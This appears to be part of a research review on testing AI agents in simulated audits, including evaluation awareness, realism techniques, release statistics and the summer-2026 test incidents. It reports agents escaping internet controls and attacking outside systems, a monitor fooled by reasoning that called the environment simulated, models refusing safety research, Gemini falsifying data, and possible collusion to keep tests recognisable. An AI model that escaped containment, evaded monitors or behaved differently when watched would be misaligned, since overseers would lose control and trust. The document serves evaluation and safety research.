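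### AISI's tests for research sabotage

AISI had already found a way to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They built a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, on top of Petri. To make it resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they inspected the requests the real program sends and copied its tools and how it manages the conversation.

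They then took real Claude Code sessions by AISI staff, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the scaffold. Since the tasks were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the environment. Most of the models did worse than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios easily, often explaining that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the ordinary sessions.

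Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may do little harm, because the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use, making *a* equal to *b* in the formula above. This is reasonable for the first few messages. But over a long real project, a model might find evidence that the situation is genuine, such as months of consistent files, and its suspicion might fade in a way that no short test reproduces.

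They built each sabotage scenario from four elements:

- the aim of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves;
- the assistant's job, such as writing training data or summarising experiments;
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model;
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

AISI's researchers found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or the early version of Opus 4.5. A grader flagged a few transcripts, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research, for example because they objected to reducing a model's autonomy. An open refusal is not sabotage, but it ends the test before the model has a chance to do the work badly in secret. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when the researchers asked for help with their actual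 work, so the refusals were not purely a product of the tests.

Without reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases, compared with 26.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't suspect a test.

The auditor can also make these figures look better than they are. When a model says it suspects a test, the auditor may go back and try another branch. Souly and colleagues point out that the model could still suspect a test in the new branch without the auditor noticing. Kissane and colleagues told the auditor to roll back whenever the model voiced suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often in the final branches, but the researchers abandoned the approach.

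### Putting the model in its real software

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran models inside the actual coding programs that customers use, rather than imitations of them. They used Dish, a Petri add-on that intercepts the messages between the program and the model so that the auditor can still write the user's messages and the tools' results.

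Dish raised the win rate for all five models tested, but the gain was statistically significant for only two. The rate rose from 9 to 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Dish didn't reduce how often models mentioned a test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated AISI's check with newer models. They started audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared the results with the original sessions. With Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as both the system under test and the judge, no single technique reached a win rate of 20 per cent. AISI's scaffold had come much closer to fooling earlier models. The two studies used different sessions and software, so this is not a clean comparison, but other results by Ahlqvist and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are harder to fool. Using standard Petri with the same auditor,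 the win rate was 66 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. (A rate above 50 per cent doesn't mean that the audits were more realistic than reality, only that Haiku 4.5 had the wrong idea of what real use looks like.)

An auditor can also take over a real session partway through. LURE, by Ivanov and Africa (2026), replays a real agent session and adds one request that tests the model's alignment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue for several turns, which can reveal behaviour that a single request would not. It starts from harmless public coding sessions, so outsiders can use it without a company's private data. The real opening is convincing, but the auditor's later messages and tool results could still make the model suspicious.

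### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues' other technique, critique refinement, uses more computation to make each of the auditor's actions more convincing:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a customer's message or a tool's output.
2. A separate copy of the model under test reads the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
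4. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main version, the auditor writes four drafts, then critiques and revises each one twice. The best version of each draft then goes into a knockout tournament. One turn therefore takes at least 31 model calls instead of one: 4 drafts, 8 critiques, 8 revisions and 11 comparisons. Extra rounds of criticism improved realism much more than extra drafts did.

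The table shows the results on up to 149 of Petri's scenarios. "Concerning behaviour" is the Petri judge's overall score for misbehaviour.

| Model under test | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

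The models also mentioned tests less often. In coding scenarios, combining critique refinement with Dish gave the highest win rate for every model, including 9 per cent for GPT-5.5. These are large relative gains, but the judge was still right about three times out of four even for the best result in the table.

Refinement can also remove what the test was meant to examine. A customer with two parcels looks suspicious, so the easiest way to make the refund scenario more realistic is to drop the second parcel, but then the agent can't make a double refund. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how closely each audit followed its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell for all four models, most sharply for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the purpose of the audit only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. In a small trial, audits of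 GPT-5.5 followed their instructions more closely when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. The win rate also rose in audits that had followed their instructions, so the drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

### More branches or more realism

To compare critique refinement with using the same computation for more attempts, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the standard auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and roll back any number of times. A typical audit then had five to nine branches. This used 0.59 to 0.81 times as much computation as refinement, depending on the model. By an estimate that corrects for savings from reusing text the models had already processed, the branches used somewhat more than refinement, so neither method had a clear advantage in budget.

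For all three models in the comparison, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audit. Part of that advantage comes from picking the worst of several attempts, but an evaluator who wants an example of a failure can do that. The branches were less realistic than the refined audits. With Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18 per cent, against 28 per cent for the refined audits on the same scenarios. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the most realistic branch was no more realistic than an ordinary audit, within the margin of error.

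More branches are better for finding the most kinds of misbehaviour in a model that doesn't seem to adapt to tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues think most current models fit this description. Refinement is better when a model has shown no misbehaviour and the evaluator suspects that it behaves well because it recognises the tests. The shop could also use many branches to find a double refund, then refine that scenario to see whether the agent still pays twice. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* names searching harder for failures without losing realism as a key next step.

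### Does awareness make models behave better or worse?

Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Some experiments with Claude support this. Anthropic identified patterns in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that represent evaluation awareness, and suppressed them during automated audits. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while results on other tests changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

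Anthropic offers another explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may simply be part of how Claude recognises misuse. If so, Claude would do the same with a real attacker. Kissane and colleagues found a little evidence of this. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from public chats, the models mentioned a possible test about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers could check the explanation more directly by suppressing test awareness while the model answers real harmful requests. If the model cooperates more there too, its suspicion was also helping it resist misuse outside tests.

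In Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware*, however, Gemini behaved hardly any better when its reasoning clearly showed that it considered the scenario artificial. Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied three sets of scenarios in which Gemini often acted unethically, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably did not. In one, an agent must complete patient records before an audit and can do so only by inventing data.

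Gemini's behaviour depended on the kind of artificial situation it inferred it was in. It behaved better when it identified a trap or a safety test, and worse when it identified a puzzle or a role-play. In a blackmail scenario, for example, it reasoned that the executive's affair and the unreachable chief executive were typical elements of a puzzle whose solution was blackmail. Sometimes it falsified data even after identifying an ethics test.

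These results show an association, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that the beliefs caused the behaviour. But the results undermine the common assumption that a model will misbehave at least as much in real use as it does in a test. They don't excuse the misbehaviour, because a real situation can also look like a puzzle.

Studies that make tests more realistic can't settle the question, because they change other things too. Lindner and colleagues (2026), whom Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, found that sabotage by Gemini agents fell almost to zero in more realistic environments with fewer nudges to misbehave. Either change could explain the drop. Critique refinement also made the audits subtler and more gradual. GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined audits no longer provoked drastic steps, such as e-mailing a regulator about documented wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.6 refused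 the blunt requests in the original audits but went along with harm hidden in routine work in the refined ones, so its score rose.

There is no standard correction for test awareness, so an evaluator has to find out for each model, and probably for each kind of scenario, whether suspicion raises or lowers the failure rate. A useful first step is to sort the transcripts by how the model described the situation, as Google DeepMind did. If the refund agent pays twice mainly when it calls the customer's story a puzzle, the shop should repeat the test with a less contrived story before deciding how serious the problem is.

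### What black-box measures cannot detect

All the realism measures above are black-box measures, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't detect a suspicion that the model never writes down. Counting mentions of a test therefore gives a minimum for awareness. Asking a model to pick out the test probably gives something closer to a maximum, because the question draws attention to clues the model might otherwise have ignored.

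Greater awareness of testing can also cast doubt on improved results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better results than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also significantly more mentions of being tested. Transcripts alone can't show how much of the improvement would remain if the model couldn't tell it was being tested.

The maximum holds only if the model performs as well as it can. In critique refinement, copies of the model under test judge how realistic its own test is. A model acting to keep its tests recognisable could approve drafts with a telltale flaw, or behave as if it took the test for real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it, because they expect evaluators could still discover such collusion in current models. Their realism win rates also come from models' judgements, which nobody checked against human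 ones.

White-box methods instead examine the model's internal signals. The *Evaluation Awareness* summary says that these signals indicated awareness in about 29 per cent of Mythos Preview's audits, and treats the model's behaviour in the other 71 per cent as more reliable. That is justified only if the method misses very little. Testers can also suppress the signals, but thezvi notes that in Opus 4.6 this reduced what the model wrote about being tested and had much less effect on unspoken awareness. A model that still behaves well after such an intervention may therefore still suspect a test.

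Some misbehaviour wouldn't show up even in a test that no judge could tell from reality. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or only after some trigger that the tests don't contain. A refund agent that misbehaves only after a real bank has cleared its payments would pass every simulation that uses fake money.

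## Keeping tests contained and using the results to decide on release

The shop could settle that doubt by connecting the test to its real bank. But then a double refund in the test would cost the shop real money, and an agent with a working email account could write to real customers. Each real connection makes a test more convincing but also gives the system something real to damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that agents had acted against outside targets during tests.

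### The incidents of summer 2026

All the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target. The evaluators had left out safeguards that customers get with the models, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability.

In July, OpenAI's agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release did most of this. The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed over an unauthorised channel.

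On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in test environments built by an outside company. A configuration mistake had left the environments connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models that they had no access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, which had happened in January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

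AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

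| Organisation | Internet access | Main changes to testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Off, but agents got past the controls | Stronger isolation; compulsory monitoring of written reasoning when its most capable models use tools in tests; staff pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
| Anthropic | On by mistake | No internet by default; a check of the environment before every evaluation; automatic blocking of escape attempts; matching rules for outside testers |
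| AISI | On deliberately | Staff must justify internet access; finer network controls; live monitoring |

Anthropic and AISI also now check that each task can be solved within the rules, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for ways outside them. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since in some of AISI's runs the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that is wrongly told it has no internet access has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

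Reading transcripts after a test is too late to contain an incident. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected that an incident from April had gone undetected for about three months, and the one from January went unnoticed for longer. But live monitors can fail too. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In another incident, the same monitor raised an alert only because of what the model wrote. It therefore makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

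A leak also makes the statistics unreliable. In AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or 21 per cent. The standard error would be about 6 points if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

### Between a sealed test and a live one

An evaluator can decide on each connection separately by asking whether the failure event depends on it. The double refund depends on the payment software, which the shop can run in a container with fake money. The bank only carries out the payments, so a simulated bank is enough.

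| What answers the agent's calls | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | The real tool's formats and faults | Answers to calls the old agent never made |
| A language model | A plausible answer to any call | A reliable record of what has changed |
| The real program in a container | The correct effect of each action | Other companies' systems |
| A read-only service | Current outside information | The effects of the agent's own actions |
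| A live service with test accounts | Nearly everything | Protection if the limits fail |

These options work best together. To replay its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools, drawing on recorded responses, the code from that time and read-only services. A read-only service has to block changes itself, because the agent may not follow an instruction to avoid them. Even a look-up can send a customer's name to another company. The simulator also has to keep its own record of the agent's simulated refunds, because a read-only bank balance won't show them.

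Isolation can make it hard to tell how a model would act in a real situation. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation, with an auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. In an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake, so the test can't show what the newer models would do if they believed everything was real.

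Recorded incidents partly get around this problem. Anthropic cut the real transcripts just before a harmful step and had models write the next turn, but did not execute it. The model being tested therefore sees genuine responses from the internet but can't reach it. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23 per cent of the time and Opus 5 every time. On the transcript of an internal research model, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. The results depend heavily on the choice of transcript, and one turn after another model's actions is weak evidence.

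### Setting the standard before seeing the results

Before it runs the tests, the shop should decide what failure rate it will accept. A team that has worked for months and then finds 12 double refunds per 100,000 cases can easily persuade itself that 15 is an acceptable limit.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes such a standard as a set of test data, a list of measures and a threshold for each. The developer stores it and tracks changes to it, as with code. The standard applies to a whole configuration, including the model, its instructions and the surrounding software. OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face incident supports this approach. It found that adding the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. Developers can therefore learn little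 about the product from testing the bare model, or about the bare model from testing the product.

Since a test uses a limited number of runs, it can pass a bad configuration by luck. Alenezi calls a release test sound at level δ if

Pr( accept | the configuration doesn't meet the standard ) ≤ δ.

Suppose the shop accepts at most 10 double refunds per 100,000 cases and sets δ at 5 per cent. By the rule of three, it can require 30,000 simulated cases without a double refund. But an agent that makes only 1 double refund per 100,000 cases would fail this test 26 per cent of the time. If the shop instead runs 47,400 cases and allows one double refund, δ stays at 5 per cent and the same agent would fail about 8 per cent of the time.

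The shop has to choose one of these rules in advance and run it once. If it repeats the 30,000-case test until the agent passes, an agent exactly at the limit has a 23 per cent chance of passing within five attempts.

The standard should also define "no worse than before". Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that taught it to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that leaving the tasks out had probably been a mistake. Because a difference that could be chance could also be real, the shop could instead require enough runs to rule out, for example, a rise of more than half.

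### Matching claims to tests

| Claim | What can support it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds can never exceed the payment | A proof about the cap in the payment software | Any number of runs without a failure |
| A double refund is possible | One case from a search, confirmed with the real software | A case that depends on a simulator error |
| Ordinary business produces fewer than 10 per 100,000 | Replay or random rollouts, checked against the old agent's record | A search that finds few failures |
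| The rate is below one in a million | Splitting or importance sampling that covers the main routes | A clean replay of 100,000 conversations |
| The new agent is no worse than the old one | Both agents in the same situations, with a margin set in advance | A difference that isn't statistically significant |

When the shop combines several tests, it can easily count the same failures twice. Suppose a replay forecasts 4 double refunds per 100,000 cases, including 1 from customers with two parcels. A search shows that this route has more steps than the replay can follow, so the shop estimates it separately by splitting and gets 2 per 100,000. This estimate replaces the 1 from the replay, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5 per 100,000. The search adds nothing to the total because it only identified which route to measure.

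Agreement between two methods can also be misleading if both use the same simulated customers or the same grader. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² on a logarithmic scale, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (1 + ρ) / 2.

If two independent estimates are each accurate to within a factor of 3, their average is accurate to within a factor of about 2.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 2.9, so the second estimate adds almost no accuracy.

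### A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of three

The shop now forecasts 5 double refunds per 100,000 cases, half the limit of 10. Suppose its past forecasts were within a factor of three of the real rate 95 per cent of the time. The real rate could then plausibly be from 1.7 to 15.

A margin of this size is realistic. The median error in OpenAI's deployment simulations was 1.5-fold, so half the forecasts were off by more than that. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95 per cent of them are within a factor of about 3.2. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI warns that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

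On the same assumption, the standard deviation of the shop's error on a log scale is ln 3 / 1.96, or about 0.56. The limit of 10 is ln(10/5), or 0.69, above the forecast of 5, which is 1.24 standard deviations. There is therefore about an 11 per cent chance that the real rate exceeds the limit. If the shop accepts only a 5 per cent chance, the forecast has to be about 4 or lower, so this agent fails.

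Running more simulations would hardly help. A million rollouts with 50 failures already have a standard error of only 14 per cent, so most of the uncertainty comes from the simulator. If the shop improved the simulator until its forecasts were accurate to within a factor of two, the same forecast of 5 would pass, with a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. The shop could also add the cap on refunds, which removes the problem, or collect real evidence while limiting the damage.

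### Releasing in stages

In shadow running, the new agent receives copies of current customers' messages, and the shop records its replies without sending them or carrying out its actions. This tests the agent on this week's requests but, like a replay, doesn't show how customers would have reacted to its replies.

Next, the shop gives the new agent a small, random share of its cases. With 200,000 refund cases a month, a 10 per cent share is 20,000. The shop decides in advance to stop if it sees five double refunds. If the real rate is 5 per 100,000, the chance of stopping is 0.4 per cent. At 50 per 100,000 the chance is 97 per cent, but at 15 it is 18 per cent. The small release will therefore probably reveal a tenfold error in the forecast but not a threefold one.

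To check the limit itself, the shop could require at most 12 double refunds in 195,000 cases. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 5 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would pass about 81 per cent of the time. Handling that many cases takes about two months with half of all customers on the new agent. The shop also has to wait for the return periods to end, because the second refund may come weeks after the first.

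If the count reaches the stopping point, the shop rolls back to the old agent. Rolling back doesn't recover the money, and the old agent takes over half-finished cases that it might not have created, so the shop should test the handover too.

Staged release suits failures that a company can afford and will notice. Even at 15 double refunds per 100,000 cases, the first 20,000 would cost the shop about $240. Staged release doesn't suit failures that do irreversible harm the first time they happen. For the most capable models, use inside the company counts as the first stage, since an agent can already do damage there. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as a risk during internal development as well as after release.

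Afterwards, the shop compares the forecast with the real rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, and uses the error to set its next margin. If only 14 of 20 real rates fall within a factor of three of the forecasts, the margin is too narrow. The forecast has to be for the version that customers used. If the shop adds the cap after making the forecast, a year without double refunds doesn't show that the forecast was good. Forecasts that pass a limit are also more likely than others to be too low, because an underestimate helps them pass. The shop never learns the real rate for an agent it rejects.

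### What the rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to define in advance which large-scale risks they will accept, to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The code lists simulations among the suitable ways to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks and adversarial tests, and calls for results that hold outside the test environment. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a required accuracy for simulations, so developers still have to make the kind of calculation the shop made.

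Developers' frameworks rely mainly on capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release when a model reaches the "High" level, and during development when it reaches "Critical". Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal that its models "do not autonomously cause harm", but this goal is not a threshold that a test result could exceed. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition covered an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Covering unreleased models matters because some of the summer's incidents involved models that were only in internal use.

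### Has simulation changed a release decision?

In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that deployment simulation had informed its deployment decisions, but it didn't name a release that the method had stopped or delayed. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI cited its simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks as evidence that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). In internal tests, it was worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope of a task and more prone to mislead users, according to *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026). Simulated tasks can measure both, so this is the most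 likely example of simulation stopping a release. But neither article describes the tests, and OpenAI may have relied on other evidence.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, and introduced isolated test environments and wider monitoring, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models.

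Simulated audits gave Anthropic too little warning before Mythos 5 attacked real systems. Until then, the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It built one after the attacks, and Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82 per cent of runs, which would have exceeded almost any limit Anthropic might have set. Such an exercise is now a standard part of the company's tests before release.
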